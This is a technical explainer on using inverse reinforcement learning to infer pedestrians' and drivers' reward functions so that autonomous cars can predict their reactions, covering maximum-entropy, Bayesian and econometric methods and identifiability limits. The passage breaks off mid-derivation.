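# Inferring people's reward functions with inverse reinforcement learning so that a robot can plan around them

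## Why a robot needs to know what other people are trying to do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what people want from what they do. An IRL method takes a record of behaviour, such as the paths that pedestrians took across a road, and looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring each action in each situation, that explains the behaviour as an attempt to score highly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two purposes: helping a machine learn a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The second purpose has a practical use in robots that move among strangers. Such a robot cannot command the people around it, so it has to plan around what they will do, and one way to predict that is to work out what they want.

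A pedestrian reaches the kerb of a street with no marked crossing or lights, and a driverless car is a few seconds away. If both keep going, they will collide, which nobody wants. But the pedestrian and the car's passengers would each rather not stop, so each side would prefer the other to give way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) treats the encounter as a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses a little, but if neither swerves, both lose a great deal. Traffic law does not solve the problem. Pedestrians have no right of way at the mid-block locations covered in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), but a car can hardly use that as a reason to keep its speed once someone has stepped off the kerb.

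### People as moving obstacles

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe the traditional design for traffic between cars. The software treats the other party as a moving obstacle, predicts where it will go, and plans to stay out of its way. The prediction can be as crude as assuming that a person will keep their current velocity. At the crossing, the software extends the pedestrian's path in a straight line over the road, marks that strip as occupied for the next few seconds, and looks for a speed that avoids it, so the car brakes. Sadigh and colleagues grant that this is physically safe, but they object that it leads to defensive driving that other people find hard to interpret.

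If a second pedestrian follows the first, and then a third, each forecast path blocks the lane again and the car stays where it is. Trautman (2013) studied this failure, known as the freezing robot problem, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. The obvious possible cause is vague forecasting, because uncertainty about a walker's position grows with every second the planner looks ahead, until the walker might be almost anywhere.

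Trautman argues that a robot would still have trouble moving through crowds even if its predictions were exact. Suppose a planner scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions, with lower scores being better, and is given the exact future path of everyone nearby. It treats those paths as fixed, so the robot must fit through whatever space they leave. As more people share the same floor, that space shrinks and even the best path's score keeps rising. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person's predicted position over more of the floor, but the problem remains without it. The forecast assigns each person one future regardless of what the robot does, while real people shift to make room. When a row of people approaches shoulder to shoulder, such a planner sends the robot all the way around them, even if they would happily have let it through.

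This problem can occur without a crowd. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) describe a car creeping across an intersection as a milder case, and they illustrate it with one robot and one pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. The robot first predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through without making room for anyone, and then plans its own path. It finds no room and dodges, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little.

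A driverless car can also get stuck at a crossing even when it correctly predicts that a pedestrian will walk. Designers commonly program these cars to yield to pedestrians unconditionally, and Soni and Fox point out that people learn this quickly and then push in front every time. Like Trautman, they call this the freezing robot problem, but the cause is different. Trautman's robot can freeze among people who have never encountered it, because its planner leaves out how they would react. A car that always yields can get stuck because people have learned that walking in front of it is free of risk. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* cites several earlier studies suggesting that always stopping may hurt traffic flow and encourage jaywalking, and that future cars may have to negotiate.

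To negotiate with people, a robot needs some model of how they respond, and a careless model is dangerous. Trautman argues against assuming that everyone in a crowd will give way to whatever path the robot picks, since this credits the robot with full control over other people and would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Sun and colleagues find a subtler version of this error at their doorway. A robot that plans both paths together, but assumes the pedestrian is as willing to deviate at the door as in open space, predicts that the pedestrian will dart through the gap and plans an equally aggressive move of its own.

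### Describing the pedestrian as someone with a goal

IRL usually describes the observed person as facing a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes one choice after another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the formal definition. A pedestrian deciding when to cross in front of a car illustrates its parts. A state *s* records what matters at one moment, such as where the pedestrian and the car are and how fast the car is going. An action *a* is something the pedestrian can do, such as wait or step out. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. For example, she waits when the car is 30 metres away, waits again when it is 20 metres away and slowing, then steps out.

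The transition dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′. For the pedestrian, these probabilities mostly describe the car, such as how likely it is to brake if she steps out now. Likewise, a driver who sees an autonomous car in the next lane may slow down or speed up, and Sadigh (2017) notes in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that this choice depends on the driver's own model of how that car drives. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the pedestrian might step out nine times in ten when the car is 40 metres away and never when it is 10 metres away.

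The reward function R(s, a) scores each situation and action, and the model assumes that the person acts so as to make the total score high, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Many methods build R from features and weights:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each feature φ is a measured quantity, and its weight w represents how much the person cares about it. For drivers, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) lists features such as the distance to the edge of the road, to the lane boundaries and to other cars. For the pedestrian, we can start with seconds of delay and whether she and the car end up in conflict.

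Soni and Fox measure the weights in seconds. A second of delay counts as one second, and a conflict counts as however many seconds a person would give up to avoid it. A conflict can be a car coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian as well as one hitting her. In their vehicle's controller, they set a conflict at 100 seconds. Suppose that letting the car pass takes 5 seconds. Stepping out with a probability p of conflict is equivalent to losing 100p seconds on average, so she should go if p is below 5 per cent and wait if it is above.

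Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the situations, the actions, the transition dynamics and a set of recorded trajectories, and looks for the reward function that best explains the trajectories. The data never contain the rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the usual log as a list of triples (situation, action, next situation) and says the missing reward makes the problem inverse. Algorithms differ in how they define "best explains".

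An analyst can't infer a pedestrian's preferences from her hesitation without knowing what she expected the car to do. A long wait might mean that she is very afraid of cars passing close to her, or only that she doubts this car's brakes.

### Adopting a reward and predicting with one

One use of an inferred reward function is to give it to the robot as a goal. Arora and Doshi's best-known example is helicopter flight, in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. A household assistant also takes its goal from a person, but it should help that person rather than copy them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that learns from someone's mornings that they want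 coffee. The robot should help them get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself. In the paper's set-up, the robot's fixed objective is the person's reward, so it succeeds when the person gets the coffee.

The other use is prediction. Arora and Doshi's examples include forecasting taxi routes and anticipating how pedestrians will interact. The car at the crossing is another example. It has its own reward function, with terms for progress and safety, and should not adopt the pedestrian's wish to go first. Her reward matters to its planner only because it helps determine what she will do. Not every robot planner keeps the person's reward separate from the robot's. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) contrasts methods that treat the person and the robot as a team with a single joint cost function and methods that give them different utilities and let each influence the other. A joint cost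 function suits two people carrying a table, but it suits the crossing poorly because the car and the pedestrian both want to avoid a collision but disagree about who should wait.

Someone with a robot assistant has a reason to teach it what she wants, because she benefits when it understands her. But a pedestrian gains nothing by showing a car how patient she is, and she may do better by looking less patient than she feels.

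A robot seems to need a less accurate reward function to predict a person's actions than to adopt her goals as its own. If a robot adopts a reward function that contains a mistake, the mistake becomes part of what it pursues. A car that only predicts can be wrong about a pedestrian's motives as long as it gets her movements right. For instance, doubling all the weights in her reward function doesn't change the best action in any situation, so confusing the two versions doesn't make the car's predictions worse. The car can also ignore anything she cares about that doesn't affect how she crosses a road.

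The car needs to know the pedestrian's motives as well as her usual path, because that path shows how she responds to only one of the plans the car could choose. Let r be the car's plan and h the pedestrian's movement. The car needs h(r), her movement as a function of its own plan, including plans that it will consider and reject. A planner that treats her as an obstacle instead fixes a single h and picks the best r against it. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the mutual dependence of r and h as a strong coupling between a vehicle's planning and its predictions.

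Two pedestrians can respond differently to the same car because they weigh the risk of a conflict differently. Suppose that for one, a conflict is as bad as losing 100 seconds, as before, and for the other it is as bad as losing 1,000. Both would lose 5 seconds by waiting. If the car brakes early, the risk is close to zero and both step out. If it holds a speed that leaves a 2 per cent risk, stepping out carries an expected loss of 2 seconds for the first pedestrian, so she still goes. For the second, the expected loss is 20 seconds, so she waits. If every car in the recordings had braked early, the forecast "she walks across" would fit both women perfectly but would not help a car decide whether to brake.

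IRL cannot determine from those recordings which reward function is correct, because both explain them equally well. An error about her motives is harmless only if it makes no difference in any situation that the car's own driving might create, which is a much stricter requirement than matching her usual path. Some of those situations may never have been recorded.

### Copying behaviour and forecasting paths without a reward

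The simplest alternative to IRL is imitation, or behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to people's recorded choices without modelling their motives. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list simplicity as its advantage and poor robustness outside the training situations as its weakness. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that it transfers because a slight change in the transition dynamics can make a learned policy useless but leaves the reward function valid, so a new policy can be computed from it. The arrival of driverless cars is such a change for pedestrians. Their habits formed around human drivers and may shift once they find that the new cars always stop, though they want to cross the road as much as before. However,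 a cloned policy that takes the car's speed as an input also responds to the car, and it may do so well where recordings are plentiful. The reward function is supposed to help in situations the recordings don't cover.

The other alternative is to predict paths with a neural network, again without any reward. *INTERACT* (2026) describes general-purpose predictors of this kind as highly accurate but only marginally useful for interactive planning, partly because most of them forecast from past movement alone and ignore what the robot car plans to do next. Conditional prediction adds the car's plan as an input. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), the car proposes a plan and a simulation moves the surrounding vehicles forward step by step, each reacting to the others, so that the planner can compare how traffic would unfold under different plans. *Conditional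 Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a conditional neural network to predict the other road users. It also uses IRL, but the car adopts the inferred reward as its own, using it to score candidate plans so that it drives more like a human.

Conditional prediction is the serious alternative to IRL at the crossing, since it also aims to estimate h(r), but it can confuse cause and effect. In recorded traffic, a car often slows because a pedestrian has already started to walk, so a network that has learned to associate slowing cars with walking pedestrians may not have learned what a pedestrian would do if the car slowed. A model of the pedestrian as someone weighing delay against danger can be used to recompute her best choice when the car's behaviour changes. However, it relies on an assumption the network does not need,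 that she really does choose in roughly this way.

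## How inverse reinforcement learning turns trajectories into a reward function

The main IRL algorithms differ in how strictly they apply that assumption. The earliest required every recorded action to be the best one the person could have taken. Later algorithms allow for people who usually, but not always, take the better option, so these algorithms are much better suited to ordinary pedestrians and drivers.

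### Treating every recorded action as the best available

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with the easiest case. The observer knows the person's whole policy and the transition dynamics, the number of situations is finite, and the reward depends only on the situation. Write R for the list of rewards, one per situation, and Pₐ for the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each situation to each other one. Label the actions so that a₁ always stands for what the person actually does, and write P₁ for its table. The value V of a situation is the total reward she can expect from there on, with each step counting for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is a little below 1. If she keeps to her policy, then

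V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable situations, so that P₁V ≥ PₐV. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this inequality from Bellman's equation, the standard rule that links the value of a situation to the values of those that follow. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every other action a:

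(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the only unknown, and the constraints are linear in R. We can therefore search for suitable rewards with linear programming, a fast standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore needed another way to choose among rewards. As The Gradient explains, their programme makes the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards. It also subtracts a penalty for the rewards' total absolute size, which leaves most situations with no reward. If the penalty is small enough, the programme rules out a reward of zero everywhere. But these criteria are the analyst's preferences and have no basis in the person's behaviour. Many other rewards also satisfy the condition, and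 theorems covered in the next section show that even unlimited data may not eliminate them.

Nobody knows a pedestrian's complete policy, but Ng and Russell proposed an algorithm that works from recorded trajectories. It guesses weights for the reward function and computes the best policy for them. It then finds new weights under which the recorded behaviour scores higher than every policy computed so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats.

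### Matching feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this loop into a method that is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert it watched, but not to recover the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected total of each feature along a trajectory, with later steps discounted. For a driver, these totals could include time spent in the right-hand lane and time spent in collision. If a policy's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the driver's, its expected total reward is within ε of the driver's too. This holds for every set of weights of length at most 1, so it holds for the driver's weights even if they are unknown.

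In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks the weights under which the driver beats all the existing policies by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the existing ones. The algorithm stops when the margin falls to ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, counting the verge on either side, and the distance to the closest car in that lane. The learned policies reproduced all five styles. In one style, the driver kept to the right-hand verge but returned to the road to hit cars. In another, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The car was in collision 6 per cent of the time in both demonstrations,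 but the learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first style and 0.009 for the second. This fits a driver who was trying to crash in the first and didn't care in the second. However, Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and they chose among the learned policies by inspection. A robot can still use this method to copy a driver, but predicting how the driver would respond to a new manoeuvre depends on the weights.

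Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's 2006 method, maximum margin planning, uses a similar margin. It looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour outscores every alternative, by a wider margin the more the alternative differs from it. In the abstract *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out that this works badly when no single policy is much better than all the others, as often happens with noisy data. They also object that feature matching is ambiguous, because many policies have the same feature totals. For example, a pedestrian who always waits 2 seconds has the same average wait as one who tosses a coin between stepping out at once and waiting 4 seconds.

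### When people don't always do the same thing

Suppose pedestrians at a kerb can cross in front of an approaching car or wait 4 seconds for it to pass. An analyst rates the risk of crossing as 1 for a wide gap and 2 for a narrow one. In the recordings, 70 per cent of people cross when the gap is wide and 30 per cent when it is narrow. The reward is −w_r per unit of risk for crossing and −w_t per second for waiting.

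If everyone has the same weights and always takes the best option, people can split at the wide gap only if the two options tie, so 4w_t = w_r. The split at the narrow gap requires 4w_t = 2w_r. Both equations hold only if both weights are zero, so assuming strict optimality gives the all-zero reward again, even though these people are clearly avoiding risk.

Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, removes the problem by making better options more likely instead of certain:

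P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b open to them. The number β measures how consistently they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best action.

In the crossing example, with β = 1, the odds of crossing rather than waiting are exp(4w_t − w_r) at the wide gap and exp(4w_t − 2w_r) at the narrow one. Taking logarithms of the observed odds gives

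4w_t − w_r = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847

4w_t − 2w_r = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w_r = 1.694, and then w_t = 0.635. To these pedestrians, a unit of risk is about as bad as 2.7 seconds of waiting.

We can now predict what they would do in a situation nobody recorded, which a table of past crossing rates can't do. Suppose the risk is 1 but the car will be past in 2 seconds. The log-odds of crossing are 2w_t − w_r = −0.424, so about 40 per cent should cross. We would need recordings of 2-second waits to test the model, because two weights can fit two percentages exactly even if the model is wrong. For a single choice like this, the model is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. IRL adds something when people make a series of choices and the value of each action depends on what they can do next.

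Under noisy rationality, doubling all the weights does change the predictions, raising the crossing rate at the wide gap from 70 to 84 per cent. Doubling β has the same effect, so analysts cannot tell the two apart from the recordings. They often set β to 1 and use the size of the weights to represent how consistent people are.

Ramachandran and Amir used this choice rule in 2007 for the first Bayesian IRL method, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

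P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) · P(R)

The result is a range of plausible rewards, each with a probability. This matters when data are scarce. If the 30 per cent at the narrow gap were 3 people out of 10, and the prior favoured no particular weights, the crossing rate for a 2-second wait could plausibly be between about 25 and 56 per cent. If they were 30 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 35 to 45 per cent. A single best estimate would be 40 per cent in both cases. Ramachandran and Amir's method is limited to small problems by its computing time, because it draws a long series of sample rewards and repeatedly works out the best behaviour as it does so.

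### The maximum entropy method

The abstract by Ziebart and colleagues also proposed a way to choose among the many behaviours with the right feature totals, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) published the full method under the same title. Each trajectory ξ has feature totals f(ξ), and f̄ is the average of these totals in the recordings. The method assigns a probability P(ξ) to every possible trajectory so that the expected totals equal f̄. Of the distributions that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice favours no trajectory more than the totals require.

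To solve the problem, attach a multiplier w to the requirement on feature totals and another, η, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero gives

−log P(ξ) − 1 + w · f(ξ) + η = 0

and rearranging gives

P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ξ′)), summed over all trajectories ξ′

The multipliers are the reward weights. Since w · f(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of that reward. This is the same noisy rationality model, applied to whole trajectories.

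The weights that fit best are those that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log-likelihood of the recordings is

L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w)

The first term has derivative f̄. For the second,

∇ log Z(w) = Σ f(ξ′) exp(w · f(ξ′)) / Z(w) = Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′) = E_w[f]

which is the average feature totals that the model expects under the current weights. So the gradient is

∇L(w) = f̄ − E_w[f]

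or observed minus expected feature totals. If people spent more time near other cars than the model expects, the weight on being near other cars goes up. Fitting stops when the totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over: the fitted model earns as much reward as the people it learned from, whatever their true weights. The curvature of L is minus the covariance of the features, which is never positive, so the search cannot get stuck on a false peak.

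In the crossing example, suppose 100 people faced each gap. Together they took 70 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 130 units of risk and waited 400 seconds. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half cross at each gap, for 150 units of risk and 400 seconds of waiting. The predicted risk is too high but the waiting matches, so the first gradient step raises w_r and leaves w_t unchanged. Once w_r reaches 0.5, the model predicts too few crossings and 541 seconds of waiting, so w_t has to rise too. The predicted and observed totals match only at w_r = 1.694 and w_t = 0.635, the weights we found before.

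This derivation treats a trajectory as something the pedestrian chooses in full. That is reasonable if her actions fix what happens next, but at a crossing the car may or may not brake. Applied directly, the formula would make trajectories in which the car brakes more likely, as if she could choose her own luck. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey dealt with this in a version called maximum causal entropy, which applies the noise only to the person's own actions. With discounting, its equations are

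π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the next situation s′, with the probabilities given by the transition dynamics. This Q differs slightly from the one in Bayesian IRL. There, the person values an action as if they would act perfectly from the next step on. Here, the value allows for choices that will stay noisy.

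Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed their method on taxi data in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, learning route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 drivers. They used the model to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip.

### The normalising sum

The difficult part of the method is computing Z, which sums over every trajectory the person could have taken. A pedestrian who decides between waiting and walking every half-second for 10 seconds has about a million possible sequences. With the equations for Q and V, a computer can avoid listing them by starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards, visiting each situation instead of each trajectory. But the number of situations also grows quickly. Describing two cars takes two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each, or eight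 numbers in total. If each number can take 20 values, there are about 26 billion situations, and the computer has to repeat the calculation every time the weights change.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided this by looking only at the neighbourhood of what the person did. Let u be the recorded sequence of controls, such as steering and acceleration, and let d be the number of values in it. Near u, they approximate the total reward by a quadratic with slope g and curvature matrix H. The sum over alternatives then becomes a Gaussian integral, which has an exact formula, and the log-likelihood is approximately

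½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Near a peak, H is negative, so the first term penalises any remaining slope. This term reaches its maximum of zero when no small change to the controls would have improved the score. The second term is larger for sharp peaks, where small changes would have lowered the person's score a lot.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a driver chooses a distance x from the lane centre, with reward −½wx², where w is the weight. The reward's slope is −wx and its curvature is −w, so the log-likelihood is −½wx² + ½ log w plus a constant, which is highest at w = 1/x². A driver who is typically 0.2 metres off centre gets a weight of 25, and one who is typically 0.5 metres off gets a weight of 4.

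The approximation doesn't require demonstrations to be as good as the full method does. If a driver takes every turn well but chooses a poor route, Levine and Koltun's method can still learn from the turns. In a simulated navigation task with examples of this kind, the earlier maximum entropy method did not learn the right policy, no matter how many examples it had. Levine and Koltun also fitted rewards to short recordings of a person driving a simulated car aggressively, evasively and as a tailgater. On new starting positions, the learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human. The learned tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the human's 115.3.

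Comparing a trajectory only with similar ones is a problem at a crossing. If a pedestrian walks in front of a car, the method compares her path with walking slightly faster or slower, but never with staying on the kerb. The approximation therefore leaves out her decision to cross, which is the best evidence of how she weighs delay against risk.

In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) generate a set of realistic alternatives to each recorded trajectory and add up the exponentials of their rewards to estimate the normalizing constant Z. When two cars are heading for the same spot, the set includes trajectories in which the driver yields and others in which the driver goes first, so the estimate accounts for that decision. Many near-copies of one trajectory would skew the estimate by counting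 too heavily, so Wu and colleagues even out the samples across the range of feature values before computing the sum.

### The same model in econometrics

Economists reached this model separately. They call it dynamic discrete choice, and John Rust's 1987 work is its usual starting point. In their account, the person doesn't choose noisily. She always takes the best option, but her reward for each one includes a private part ε that the analyst cannot see. At the kerb, she crosses if

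−w_r × risk + ε_cross > −w_t × wait + ε_wait

In the economists' account, each pedestrian's reward has a private component, which may reflect being late for work or carrying shopping. If these components are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of crossing is exactly the noisy-rationality formula. Kang proves that the match extends to sequences of choices: when the private components average zero and the scale of the noise is the same, the two models have the same Q and the same policy. Recorded behaviour therefore cannot show which account is true. The economists' account does suggest a way to improve predictions, because some apparent noise may have a cause that a car could observe, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone.

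Rust's estimation method has an inner loop that solves the person's whole decision problem for a candidate reward, and an outer loop that adjusts the reward to fit the data better. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), we can calculate the differences in value between actions directly from how often people choose each one. We used the same shortcut at the kerb, where we calculated from a 70 per cent crossing rate that crossing was worth 0.847 more than waiting.

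Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL researchers mostly want to train machines from demonstrations, whereas economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. In one of their examples, taxes on new cars in Denmark had long been high and had varied little. Economists inferred what car owners cared about and used this to predict the effects of lower taxes. Similarly, a car choosing how to approach a pedestrian has to predict how the pedestrian would respond to actions it may not have seen tried.

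### Speed, guarantees and uncertainty

Recent work has reduced the computation needed to solve the person's decision problem repeatedly. Kang describes a 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues that fits Q directly by gradient descent. One part of its objective makes the recorded choices probable, and the other makes Q consistent from one step to the next. The recordings usually show only one outcome of each action, so a simple squared error would count chance variation as inconsistency, and the method corrects for this. As an example of IRL at very large scale, Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference model for Google Maps, published in 2024, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

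Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, improve the guarantees for rewards built from weighted features and fitted by a form of the maximum entropy method. Even the best possible weights may leave a gap between the model's distribution over trajectories and the person's. They prove that any gap beyond this shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n, so 100 times as much data now improves the guarantee about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The proof holds even if the person's reward is not of the assumed kind, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights for the chosen features, which may still predict poorly. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but only when each direction is counted by how much it affects the fit, so directions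 that don't affect it can remain undetermined. For example, if the wait at a crossing were always 4 seconds and the risk always 1, the recordings would fix only the difference 4w_t − w_r, and more of them would not separate the two weights.

Bajgar and colleagues tackle the cost of Bayesian IRL. Getting from a reward to Q means solving the whole decision problem, but getting from Q back to the reward takes one step:

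R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

One Bayesian IRL method trains a neural network to give a range of plausible Q-values for each situation and action, then uses the Bellman equation to convert these into a range of plausible rewards. It was tested on grid worlds, a lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels. It would be useful in a car because the model could indicate when it has too little data about a type of encounter to predict it well.

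### A model of one driver

Sadigh applied the maximum entropy method to a person driving among autonomous cars. The reward is a weighted sum of five features:

| Feature | How it is measured |
|---|---|
| Road edge | c₁ exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge of the road |
| Lane centre | The same kind of curve, with d the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v is the car's speed and v_max the speed limit |
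| Heading | How closely the car points along the road |
| Closeness to the other car | An elongated bell curve around the other car, stretched along its heading |

The exponential curves are large only at close range, so the edge of the road hardly affects a driver 3 metres away from it but does affect one who is about to leave the road. The closeness feature is longer than it is wide because being 2 metres behind a moving car is more dangerous than being 2 metres to the side of it. All five features vary smoothly, which Levine and Koltun's approximation requires.

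To fit the weights, Sadigh maximises the probability of the person's recorded controls u_H, given the starting state x₀ and the robot car's controls u_R:

P(u_H | x₀, w) = exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

The integral serves as Z and runs over everything the person could have done with the robot's plan held fixed. Once the weights are known, a planner can put in a different u_R and compute what the person would probably do in response, which is the function h(r) that the car needs.

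The data came from a single driver in a simulator, surrounded by autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes and never reacted, so the driver had nothing to gain from trying to make another car yield. The features also leave out comfort, whereas Wu and colleagues include acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Sadigh acknowledges that the features are simple but considers the model good enough for a planner to influence people's driving, and she later tested this in a user study. She also notes that drivers differ and that the same driver can be more aggressive at some times than at others, so weights fitted to one person may be only a starting point for predicting another.

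## What mathematics says can be learned from a rational person's behaviour

More recordings of the driver in Sadigh's simulator would make the fitted weights more precise, but some questions about a person's reward can't be answered with any number of recordings. To find out which questions these are, theorists assume the best possible case. The analyst has unlimited data, and so knows π(a | s) exactly in every situation that occurs, as well as the transition dynamics and the discount γ. The person chooses exactly according to the noisy-rationality model, without the biases of real people. A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the person's behaviour under these conditions.

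### What unlimited recordings leave open

No recordings can separate the overall scale of the reward from β, so we can't determine that scale. We can still learn the ratios between weights, such as how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one unit of risk.

Adding the same constant to every reward also doesn't change her behaviour, since every action gains equally. This assumes that she keeps receiving rewards whatever she does. If the rewards stopped when she reached the far kerb, a bonus for every second would give her a reason to cross slowly.

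A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about their reward than one who sometimes does. If everyone crosses at a 4-second gap, we learn only that 4w_t is larger than w_r, but if 70 per cent cross, we can also work out how much larger. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Noisily rational behaviour determines how the person's reward ranks all policies in the environment where it was recorded, whereas perfectly optimal behaviour in general determines only which policies are best.

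Then there are situations that never occur. A noisily rational pedestrian tries every action sooner or later, so the situations missing from unlimited recordings are the ones that traffic never produced. One example is the crossing where the risk is always 1 and the wait always 4 seconds. If 70 per cent of people cross there, the recordings give us a single equation:

4w_t − w_r = 0.847

The weights we found earlier from two gaps, w_t = 0.635 and w_r = 1.694, satisfy this equation. So do w_t = 0.212 and w_r = 0, which describe people who don't mind risk. For a car that will be past in 2 seconds, the first pair predicts that 40 per cent of people will cross and the second predicts 60 per cent. If we assume only that nobody enjoys risk, the share who cross could be anything from almost zero to 60 per cent.

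Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that an analyst can detect this kind of gap in the data from the curvature of the fitting objective, before relying on the weights. Here the objective is completely flat in one direction, since raising w_t by 1 and w_r by 4 together leaves the fit unchanged. If the analyst adds recordings of the narrow gap, which has a risk of 2, the objective curves in every direction.

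### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity remains even if the recordings cover every situation. It follows from the equations of the maximum causal entropy method, which say that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and that Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Combining them gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The recordings supply log π(a | s), but nobody observes V, the value that the person attaches to each situation. So put any function v in its place and define

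R_v(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

To see what someone with this reward would do, try v as their value function. Then

Q(s, a) = R_v(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = log π(a | s) + v(s)

log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)) = v(s) + log Σ_b π(b | s) = v(s)

where the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and for γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. The policy is therefore exp(Q(s, a) − v(s)), which is π(a | s) again. Every choice of v gives a reward that explains the recordings perfectly.

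Any two of these rewards differ by a term of the form

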